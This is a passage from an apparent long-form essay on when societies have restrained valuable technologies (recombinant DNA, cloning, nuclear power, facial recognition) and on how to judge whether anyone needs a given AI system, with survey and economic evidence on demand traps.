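Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning.

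She also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that a huge need doesn't guarantee quick development, but it wasn't a refusal, and people did eventually develop penicillin.

Matthijs Maas offers a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Inventors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas thinks that even a long list understates how often restraint has occurred, because people are less likely to remember weapons that were never built than those that armies used.

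His list also has the opposite problem, because it includes projects that may simply have been bad ideas, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit. Another entry is a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", which DARPA, the American military research agency, dropped in the early 1990s, moving the money to more applied computing. That decision isn't a precedent for stopping AI over its dangers.

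AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others, or for ethical reasons. By October 2023 the group had investigated only three such cases. Because the project looks for successes, its list can show that restraint sometimes works but not how often.

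### Five cases of restraint

#### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally turn harmless microbes into ones that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg brought together a small group of scientists, and in July they published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

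About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and reporters. They had little data, but they agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines, ending a complete stop of about seven months. Governments then relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that after twenty years most of these experiments were unregulated and nobody had documented any hazard to public health.

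Holding back required fairly little sacrifice, though not everybody thought so at the time. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer.

The moratorium held across borders without a treaty. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key part in writing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks the process worked because researchers raised the safety concerns themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. The researchers also wanted their work to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves.

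This last motive has attracted criticism. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". An essay shared by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy for a while but eventually made the public distrust them.

Amodei's call to slow down resembles Berg's letter in that a person doing the work raised the alarm, but commercial interests were weaker in Berg's case. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing during the moratorium, but the industry barely existed. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest is strong. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same point about AI, saying that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals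 rarely do.

#### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and in the three decades since, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Grace notes that countries have also barely pursued human genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the authorities sent him to prison.

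Grace thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive, which would make the restraint impressive, but that advantage seems doubtful. Most attempts to clone animals fail, so a fertility clinic that offered human cloning would be selling a dangerous procedure to customers who have other ways to have a child. A government that wanted cleverer citizens would wait about twenty years for any return, whereas a company that trains a better model can sell it within months. The case still shows that widespread moral disgust can hold back a technology for a long time when little money is at stake.

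#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test because it was already working and worth a lot of money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance from 1964, when a utility cancelled a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy has had no working nuclear power station for more than three decades. Germany decided to close its plants in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and shut down its last reactors in 2023.

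AI Impacts gives a rough order-of-magnitude estimate of the losses, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The deaths are presumably from air pollution from the coal and gas plants that ran instead.

These countries could leave nuclear power because they had other ways to make electricity and because leaving didn't make them vulnerable to their neighbours. France kept using nuclear power, and although Germany may have paid more for electricity after leaving, it did not lose its independence. A country can evidently do without a kind of product it dislikes, even a valuable one. But its refusal won't stop the technology elsewhere, and someone who fears superintelligence needs it to be stopped elsewhere too.

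#### Nuclear weapons

The weak form has exceptions. Few technologies offer more power over rivals than the nuclear bomb, but not every state able to build one has one. According to Maas, between 31 and 38 states started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most of them gave it up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned radiological weapons, which were meant to spread radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller designed a 10-gigaton bomb that nobody built.

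But the states that were ahead didn't give up their bombs. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most researchers take the plan's failure as a warning. One lesson they draw is that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. China's state press made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan in September 2026.

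Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had another source of security, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Making a bomb also requires large, conspicuous plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, so a state that cheats risks being caught. Training a frontier model requires large data centres, so violations of a limit on AI may also be hard to hide, at least until better algorithms make smaller data centres sufficient.

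#### Police facial recognition

Governments have also refused particular uses of AI. By July 2023 more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, although some later reversed those decisions, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). One of the errors behind such bans happened in Michigan, where police arrested Robert Williams, who is black, after a $5.5 million system misidentified him from blurry footage. They held him for 30 hours before admitting the mistake.

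When a city bans a police technology, detectives lose some leads, though it is hard to say how many, and they can still use older methods. A city council controls its own police budget, so it can impose the ban without anyone else's agreement, but the next council can repeal it just as easily.

In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement, according to Prospect. Critics had argued that architects who cared about prisoners could at least design these places more humanely, a version of the usual objection that if you refuse the work, somebody worse will do it. The ban can't guarantee that no one will build an execution chamber, but it means the profession no longer lends its skill and reputation to building one.

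### Limits that failed or did harm

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning germ weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty. The biologists kept their informal promise, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty by running a secret weapons programme. The biologists probably found it easier to keep their word because they published their work and had little to gain by cheating.

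Software is hard to restrict because it is easy to hide. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit strong encryption, partly by restricting exports, but by 2000 it had largely given up because anyone could copy the code and businesses needed it to sell things online. An AI model with published weights would be just as hard to contain.

Some limits held that should not have. Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. At that rate it killed 15 million people over 30 years. The ban caused at most that many deaths, and probably far fewer, since developers still had no vaccine on the market many years after the ban ended.

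A more recent example, from AI Impacts, is the reluctance to run challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The group estimates that this reluctance led to between 100,000 and a million deaths and cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. It attributes the reluctance to what it calls asymmetric justice, meaning that an ethics board is blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not if patients die while waiting for a vaccine. An agency that licensed AI systems would face the same incentive, because everyone would know if it approved a dangerous model, but people who died because it delayed a cure would never learn that the cure could have saved them.

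The fear behind the gene-splicing moratorium also turned out to be mistaken, but the moratorium did little damage because it was short and came with a conference to decide what would happen next. Berg and Singer recommend this approach in general and complain that regulators often keep strict rules long after they know that a risk is small. A pause on AI could fairly easily copy this arrangement by including a review date.

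*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model that counts both learning by waiting and learning by use. It shows that a pause can be sensible even if the danger proves imaginary, because going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if a technology that people cannot undo turns out to be too dangerous. The paper concludes that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful models did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. The incidents of summer 2026 cast some doubt on the claim about harm, though Amodei agrees with the claim about learning.

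### When restraint lasts

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI on conditions that seem to matter. The entries are judgements, and five cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

| Case | What people gave up | Who could break the limit | Would others notice? | Substitutes | Moral disgust | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Months of research | A small scientific community | Usually, once results appeared | Slower methods | Little, mostly fear | Seven months, then looser rules |
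| Human cloning | Little | Many laboratories | Not reliably | Other ways to have a child | Strong | About 30 years so far |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Governments and utilities | Yes | Coal, gas, imports | Some, mixed with fear | Decades in Italy |
| Nuclear weapons | Great military power | A few dozen states | Often | Allies' protection | Strong | Decades, but not for the leaders |
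| Police facial recognition | Some leads | Any police force under a ban | Sometimes | Ordinary detective work | Divided | A few years in some places |
| Frontier AI | Enormous profit and power | A handful of companies, for now | Large training runs, yes; algorithms, no | Existing models, in part | Little so far | Not yet tried |

In all five cases, some kind of substitute made refusal tolerable. Disgust helped but wasn't necessary, since the biologists stopped without it. The number of groups able to use a technology mattered less than one might expect, perhaps because the many laboratories that could attempt cloning had little reason to.

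Profit is the biggest obstacle to refusing frontier AI. The four biggest American spenders plan to invest $720 billion in 2026, over 70 times AI Impacts' highest estimate of what countries lose in a year by refusing nuclear power. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that few past technologies, if any, could have raised economic output tenfold, so history offers little evidence about restraining one that could. The paper finds no compelling reason to think that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects for several decades. It accepts that regulation might delay them, which is all most advocates of pacing want.

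Maas also argues that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that took many years and earned nothing along the way, especially when one institution controlled the whole project. New AI models, by contrast, earn money as soon as they go on sale, and several rivals are building them.

Relatively few actors can build frontier AI, which makes it easier to restrain, but this advantage is shrinking. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. It warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to agree that they should, though it says nobody knows how far chips would have to spread before that happened.

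Existing models can partly substitute for better ones, and businesses that have barely started using them could wait for the next generation without much hardship. An army that expects its enemy to have a better model could not wait as easily, so governments might not accept a substitute that would satisfy customers.

Particular uses of AI can look much easier to refuse. One example is a system that could decide by itself to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody would profit from selling it widely, only nine states have such weapons, human commanders can do the job, and most people find the idea horrifying. The only difficulty would be checking compliance, because no inspector can see what software runs in a foreign command centre. The promise on military decisions that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit would be just as hard to check.

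Software that makes sexual images of children provokes even stronger disgust, and respectable companies lose nothing by refusing to offer it. But anyone with a suitable open-weight model and a good home computer could run it in private. A ban can keep the software out of app stores and send people to prison without eliminating it, just as laws against most crimes don't eliminate those crimes.

Products such as companion chatbots for children fall somewhere in between. Companies want the revenue and parents disagree about the harm, but companies have to offer the products openly, so officials could easily see whether one was breaking a ban. A country could also refuse such products without weakening its security relative to a rival. Keeping voters' support would be harder, as the cities that repealed their facial recognition bans found, particularly if legislators waited until millions of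 families relied on the product.

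## What it means to say that society needs an AI system

A country that can refuse a class of AI systems may still have no good reason to. One way to decide is to ask whether anybody needs the systems, meaning that people would be seriously worse off without them, given the alternatives they have. Ministers and companies often say that a country needs an AI system when they mean that people want it, that customers will pay for it, or that it would help the country get ahead of a rival.

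In *When not to design, build, or deploy*, Biega, Fish and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers can't separate the choice of problems to work on from the question of how people should decide together which technologies "our societies need and want". Needs and wants can conflict, so it helps to distinguish them first.

### Need, want, demand and advantage

People usually need a thing for some purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, we learn little from "Mary needs a hat" until we hear that she wants to avoid sunburn, and an arsonist's need for a match gives nobody a reason to supply one. The political theorist Brian Barry concluded that only the purposes matter and that need requires no special account. The philosopher David Wiggins disagreed, because he thinks the purpose of some needs, avoiding harm, is already part of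 what the word means, so nobody has to ask why a starving person needs food. Wiggins calls a need vital if going without would seriously harm the person, the need is hard to change, and almost nothing else would do.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asks whether a person who needs something could give up the desire behind the need. If you need a chatbot only because you would like a funny poem for a birthday card, you could drop the wish and come to no harm. A sick person needs medicine whether they want it or not. Frankfurt puts addictions in between, because addicts can't rid themselves of the desire and suffer when they go without. This creates a problem for AI, because a company could make an app so compulsive that its users need it in Frankfurt's sense, then cite that need as a reason to keep selling it. Anyone deciding whether to build a system should therefore ask what harm people would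 suffer if they had never had it.

David Braybrooke's account is easier to apply. He says something is a basic need if people without it couldn't carry out the roles of parent, householder, worker and citizen. His list goes well beyond survival to include education, companionship and recreation. He sets aside needs that come from a particular project. A novelist may need software that keeps track of 200 characters, but that doesn't make the software a basic need.

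The economist Amartya Sen instead asks what people are able to do. A "capability" in his sense is a real option, such as being well nourished, whether or not the person takes it up. On this view, automatic captions are valuable to a deaf student because they make it possible to follow any lecture, including those the student skips. Sen's approach gives weight to freedom, but it also counts trivial options, such as being able to buy a sports car. He therefore singles out "basic" capabilities for judging poverty, and for that purpose his approach and the need theorists' require much the same things.

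Demand is what people or organisations will use or pay for under present conditions. It can be strong even when there is no need, and people in desperate need may create little demand because those without money attract few investors.

National advantage is different again, because it is relative. If the United States needs better models than China to stay ahead, China needs better models than the United States for the same reason, and they can't both have them. Protection from attack is a real need that both countries could in principle meet, so an official who says the country needs a system for its security ought to name the attack it would prevent. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) argues that governments treat the race between states as a given, although racing may stop them adopting AI in ways that serve the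 common good. He wants them to be willing to call some uses undesirable. He expected AI to remain far more limited than it has, but his point about the race doesn't depend on that.

### Questions to ask about a system

A complete claim of need has the form "X needs S for purpose P, given alternatives A". X is a group of people, S is the system, P is what they would use it for, and A is everything they could do instead. A claim that is true for one group can be false for another. For example, a clinic with no radiologist may need software that a hospital with ten radiologists doesn't.

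The form can be turned into questions:

1. What problem would the system solve, and how badly off are people if nobody solves it?
2. Whose problem is it?
3. Does the system work, for these people and in this place?
4. Would something simpler or less harmful do?
5. Who bears the cost?
6. What do people lose if nobody builds it?

People tend not to ask whether the system works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied 283 reported cases of harm from AI products that failed. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people, one of whom, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Raji and colleagues point out that weighing a product's benefits against its drawbacks makes sense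 only if the product works.

Those cases date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has improved enormously since then, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems fail. But better AI wouldn't fix all of the failures. Raji and colleagues describe attempts to infer from a person's face whether they are a criminal, which even a better model couldn't do because the information isn't in the photograph.

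### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure it with antibiotics since the mid-twentieth century. Many patients live far from a radiologist who could read their chest X-ray. Software can read the X-ray instead and flag people who may have the disease, and a laboratory then tests their sputum to check whether they do. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for screening people aged 15 and over.

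How much anyone needs an AI system depends on the alternatives. Suppose that 1,000 people come to a clinic, 20 of them have tuberculosis, and the laboratory can test only a little over 300. AI screening software flags 90 per cent of those with the disease and 30 per cent of those without it. It would flag 18 + 294 = 312 people, and the laboratory would find 18 of the 20 cases. Testing 312 people at random would find about six. A nurse who chose the people with the worst coughs would probably do better than chance, and the clinic needs the software only to the extent that it would find more cases than the nurse. If the laboratory could test all 1,000 people, the clinic wouldn't need the software.

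A health ministry would still have to check that the software works on its own patients. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies comparing diagnostic software with doctors, in which the typical study used only four experts and the risk of bias was high. They also mention a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals had installed before outside researchers found that it performed poorly.

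In the example, 294 healthy people have an unnecessary test and some anxious days, and two sick people go home believing they are well. Those harms matter, but they are much smaller than leaving 12 more people undiagnosed. The claim of need is therefore strong for a clinic that has an X-ray machine, a laboratory and medicine but no radiologist. It fails if the clinic has no medicine, because nobody can treat the patients it finds. The need may also be temporary, since a country could train enough radiologists in twenty years, though today's patients can't wait for them.

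### Live facial recognition in the street

British police use cameras that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. They want to solve a serious problem, because people need to be safe from violent criminals. But opponents can also appeal to a need, since Braybrooke's list of basic needs includes freedom from harassment. In February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson in London after the system matched his face to a picture of his brother, and they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

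Whether the system works depends on what it is for. It recognises faces very accurately. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and had ten false alerts. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force credits the cameras with 962 arrests over that year, or about one for every 3,100 faces. More than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Other forces have made fewer arrests per face scanned. Figures in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* work out at one arrest for every 15,600 faces in Hampshire. Suffolk police scanned 82,590 faces in August and made four arrests, two of them during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts.

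It is harder to show that the cameras reduce crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime fell by 10.5 per cent during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, compared with the same months a year earlier. That comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from the effects of anything else that changed in Croydon. Researchers quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* found that earlier trials had produced no clear evidence of operational benefits. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has admitted it keeps no central record of the resulting arrests or convictions.

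Ordinary detective work is the obvious alternative to live facial recognition, but it sometimes fails. The Croydon pilot led to the arrest of a woman whom police had wanted for more than 20 years, according to Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*. To judge whether society needs the system, one would have to know how many of the 962 people officers wouldn't have found without it, which a count of arrests doesn't show.

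Everyone who walks past a facial recognition camera bears some of the burden, and mistakes may fall unevenly. Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people, though the police say the sample is too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If a third were Black, and everyone scanned were equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 300 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18 times. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex Police suspended its cameras in March 2026 after a study found racial bias. The force has since revised its procedures and said it was confident that it could resume using the cameras.

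The purpose can also change after the cameras are installed. The government's plan to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement" emerged in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the system recorded 10,264 faces and produced two alerts in trials at the port of Holyhead. Evidence that police need cameras to catch rapists doesn't show that officials need them to find people who have overstayed a visa, so everyone should return to the first question when the purpose changes.

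Many members of the public seem to reason in roughly this way. The government received 13,845 responses to a consultation on police use of biometrics and facial recognition, and many argued that police should use the technology only where there is a "demonstrable operational need" and less intrusive methods would fail. The campaign group Privacy International (2026) wanted officials to start by asking whether to deploy it at all. The government promised a new law and an independent oversight body in its reply, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The High Court had dismissed a challenge by Thompson and a campaigner in April, but it ruled on whether the police policy set sufficient legal limits, not on whether London needs the cameras.

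At most, the evidence supports the claim that police may need live facial recognition to find particular dangerous people in places where they have grounds to expect them. The planned law would require such grounds. The case for scanning 400,000 people during routine policing is much weaker.

### A general writing assistant

Most people who use AI to polish an email could have sent it unpolished, so for them the assistant is a convenience. But someone with severe dyslexia, or a migrant who has to answer a tax demand in a second language, could fail without help in what Braybrooke calls the role of citizen. A friend or an advice centre might provide that help, if there is one nearby. The same assistant therefore meets a need for a few people and a want for millions, and a single judgment about whether people need it would be wrong about one of the two groups.

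Whether people need a product can also change because others use it. The philosopher David Miller defines some needs by what a decent life requires in a particular society, so literacy is a need in any technologically advanced one. If other job applicants all send flawless letters written with an AI assistant, those who can't will be worse off than before anyone had an assistant. The Encyclopedia lists refrigeration and internet access among the things that people once only wanted and now widely regard as needs.

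### Where general-purpose models break the test

The model behind the writing assistant can also write software, explain a blood test and draft messages for a fraudster. Nobody can fill in P for such a model, because its developers don't know most of its future uses. Without P, one can't list the alternatives either. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that it is also difficult to say anything definite about how well general-purpose systems work, because developers struggle to design representative tests of them.

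A society can respond by applying the questions to each class of systems and judging the underlying model by the arguments about risk and pace. This is sensible but incomplete, because by the time someone proposes a particular product, a company has already trained the model and may have published its weights. A regulator could also ask what the next model would do for a specific purpose that existing models can't. A hospital whose scanner software isn't good enough could answer that question. But this test tends to undervalue new models, since their most valuable uses may be ones nobody has thought of.

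Superintelligence is an extreme case of this difficulty. Its supporters say it could cure diseases, and a cure is clearly a vital need in Wiggins's sense. But need theorists distinguish a need from its "satisfiers", the things that could meet it. Sick people need a cure, and superintelligence is one possible satisfier. Others include specialised systems for designing drugs, today's general models, and more money for clinical trials. Nobody can test whether superintelligence would work, because it doesn't exist, and everyone would bear the risk, including people who would never have agreed to it. Some patients also need treatments that have already been discovered. Tuberculosis, for example, is curable but still kills a million people a year.

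The best reply concerns ageing. Many of the deaths that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would prevent come from diseases of old age, and no weaker system may be able to cure those in time for people who are now 70. If so, only superintelligence could meet their need. This may be true, but nobody can currently check it. Even if it is, a need is a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and its weight depends partly on the burden that meeting it puts on everyone else. A society that wants to cure disease therefore has reason to prefer the narrowest system that would do it, and curing disease is an argument for superintelligence only once narrower systems have visibly fallen short.

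### What people say when asked

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, think the public should judge concrete uses, because rules about general-purpose models are too vague to apply. They surveyed 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnic groups, recruited online. Participants read descriptions of an AI much like the chatbots of the time and of one five to ten years ahead. Each thought of possible uses, chose the one that AI would change most, and described the harms and benefits of developing it. Then, unusually for such a survey, they imagined that society had banned that use or never developed it.

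Eighty-three per cent of participants said that developers should build their chosen use. That figure is probably too high as a guide to AI in general, since people were judging their own ideas. The harm they expected from not having the system predicted their verdict better than the benefits or harms they expected from having it, so people seem to reason about need without using the word. About 17 per cent of the answers on what people would lose without the system mentioned no harm.

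For a follow-up, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, chose the uses themselves. They showed 197 people five descriptions each, either of AI in professional jobs or of AI for personal health, and asked whether developers should build it, why, and what would change their minds. Their average scores work out at these percentages:

| Proposed AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
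|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Primary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

Participants were almost evenly split on an AI lawyer, with 52 per cent in favour. An AI telemarketer shows the gap between demand and need most clearly, because companies would buy it but the people it calls would rather it didn't exist, or at least wouldn't use it. More than half the participants said that how well the system works could change their minds. They gave more reasons based on principle for an AI teacher than for any other use. One wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary".

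Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Average ratings ran from 1.31 out of 7 for letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an assistant. Perceived risk and benefit explained 70 per cent of the variation, and adding whether a use seemed dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability raised this to 91 per cent. Some of this may come from people choosing answers that matched their overall opinion. When the team corrected for that as strictly as they could, the five qualities explained 47 per cent. Still, an inquiry that considered only risks and benefits would miss part of what people object to.

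These surveys measure what people find acceptable, which is only loosely connected to need. None asked participants to compare the system with a simpler remedy. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people were more accepting of the uses they had experienced, so such surveys partly measure familiarity.

### Objections

#### Paternalism

Someone has to decide what other people need, and they may decide badly. The philosopher James Griffin imagines scholars who must choose between a larger library and exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their health, which looks like a need, but they prefer the library, and it seems odd to insist on the equipment.

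This is a good objection to letting officials forbid whatever they consider unnecessary. Most of what people buy is unnecessary, and an adult who enjoys a writing assistant owes nobody a justification. But a finding that nobody needs a system does matter when taxpayers fund it, when its users are children, or when it burdens people who can't decline it, as street cameras do. In those cases someone is already deciding on others' behalf. Braybrooke and other need theorists also want the people concerned to take part in the decision, which answers much of the objection.

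Sen's supporters would go further and let people choose whether to use a system. That works for the nutrition planner but not for cameras that scan everyone. People's choices also deserve less weight where they have lowered their expectations to fit what they can get. For example, patients who have never met a doctor may be content with a chatbot even if they need a doctor.

#### Needs that nobody could state

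Defenders of the market say that people often learn what they need only after someone sells it to them. A participant in *Particip-AI* wrote that if nobody develops a technology, "we won't know what we are missing out on". A committee that demanded proof of need in advance would reject many good products, and nobody would learn of the mistake.

The argument that market demand shows what society needs is strong for products that are cheap, easy to withdraw and paid for by their users, such as writing assistants. It is much weaker where the buyer and the person affected are different, as with telemarketing. Markets also miss some obvious needs. Penicillin was neglected for years, and people with tuberculosis mostly can't pay for software. A sale also doesn't prove a need, because people sometimes regret what they buy.

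A limited trial lets people discover an unexpected use without committing everyone to it, but only if somebody decides beforehand what result would count as failure. The police trials that the Birmingham researchers criticised ran for years without settling whether the cameras were worth having.

#### Disagreement about a good life

The more exactly a list of needs specifies what people require, the fewer people accept it. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of a book by Len Doyal and Ian Gough, Soper notes that hardly anyone denies that people need to avoid serious harm. Relativists object when a theorist specifies what would meet that need everywhere. But a list vague enough for relativists to accept doesn't help a health minister decide what to buy.

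Disagreement about what makes a good life matters less for some systems than for others. Everyone wants tuberculosis treated. In the dispute over street cameras, both sides want safety and privacy, but they disagree about how many arrests the cameras add and how much each is worth. Better evidence could settle the question of arrests, leaving a smaller dispute about the value of safety and privacy.

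The AI schoolteacher is the hardest kind of case, because some people think children need to learn from a human and wouldn't change their minds even if the software raised every pupil's marks. Redesigning the system can sometimes help even in such cases. One participant in the 2025 study would accept an AI that screened applications for government benefits as long as it didn't make the decisions. Another supported the AI teacher partly because it could teach children who can't leave their beds. Someone who rejects the AI schoolteacher in general might well accept it for those children, who may otherwise have no teacher at all.

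## How demand, funding and habit decide what gets built

Outside a few regulated fields such as medicine, an AI company doesn't have to show that anybody needs a product before building it. Companies build what customers will buy and investors will finance, and they usually start from products and tools that people already know. This often produces useful systems, but it can also produce ones that few people would want if they could decide together, because what sells, attracts funding or feels familiar isn't quite the same as what people need.

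### Demand

#### When users wish a product did not exist

Economists often measure what a free product is worth to people by asking how much money they would want for giving it up. Leonardo Bursztyn, an economist at the University of Chicago, and three co-authors suspected that this method misleads when a product makes life worse for people who don't have it. A student might insist on keeping TikTok because everybody else is on it, and still wish that nobody was.

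Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. They asked the students to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks:

1. You deactivate your account and everyone else keeps theirs.
2. You deactivate your account, and the researchers also pay the other participating students at your university to leave.
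3. All the participating students deactivate their accounts, including you.

The most recent figures come from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to leave on their own and $39 to leave if others on campus did too. When asked about everyone leaving, themselves included, they could either ask for money or offer to pay, and on average they offered to pay $24. Including students without an account raised the average offer to $43.

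These answers imply a dollar value for being left out. Suppose a world without TikTok is worth zero to a student, having it when others do is worth *u*, and going without it when others have it is worth *n*. The first answer measures *u* − *n* and the third measures *u*, so *u* is about −$24 and *n* is about −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off every four weeks but would be $79 worse off as the only one to quit, so they stay. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a product market trap.

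Users disagreed, which the average doesn't show. In the 2023 version of the study, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. When the researchers asked why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The team ran the same experiment on map apps, and people still valued those when everyone would lose them, so it's unlikely that the students simply disliked phones or misunderstood the question.

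A company can therefore raise demand by making life worse for people without its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from other phones in green bubbles, so that everyone can see who doesn't have one.

#### Parents and AI for homework

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on generative AI. The researchers asked 993 American parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child. Each parent named a price for each of four cases, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the other teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in a hundred, the researchers drew a cash bonus at random. If the parent's price was higher than the bonus, they got the subscription, and otherwise they got the cash, so nobody could gain by lying about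 their price.

Parents offered $1.83 more for AI for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using it. As that share rose from 20 to 80 per cent, their offers rose by more than 60 per cent. Half the parents had also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI but offered just as much for it. Fifty-seven per cent of them would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents.

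One parent who allowed AI explained, "I don't want them to fall behind their peers". In follow-up experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI barely changed parents' opinion of its quality, so there is little support for the alternative explanation that parents took other people's use as a sign that AI was good.

This is weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok experiment. Parents could say they would like a ban without giving anything up, and most who hadn't read the warning didn't want one. The researchers also dropped the half of their recruits who misunderstood how the payment worked. And peer pressure doesn't explain all of the demand. An increase of $1.83 for every ten points comes to about $11 between 20 and 80 per cent, so the average offer at 20 per cent must have been below about $18. If the same trend continued until no other teenager used AI, parents would still pay roughly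 half of what they would at 80 per cent.

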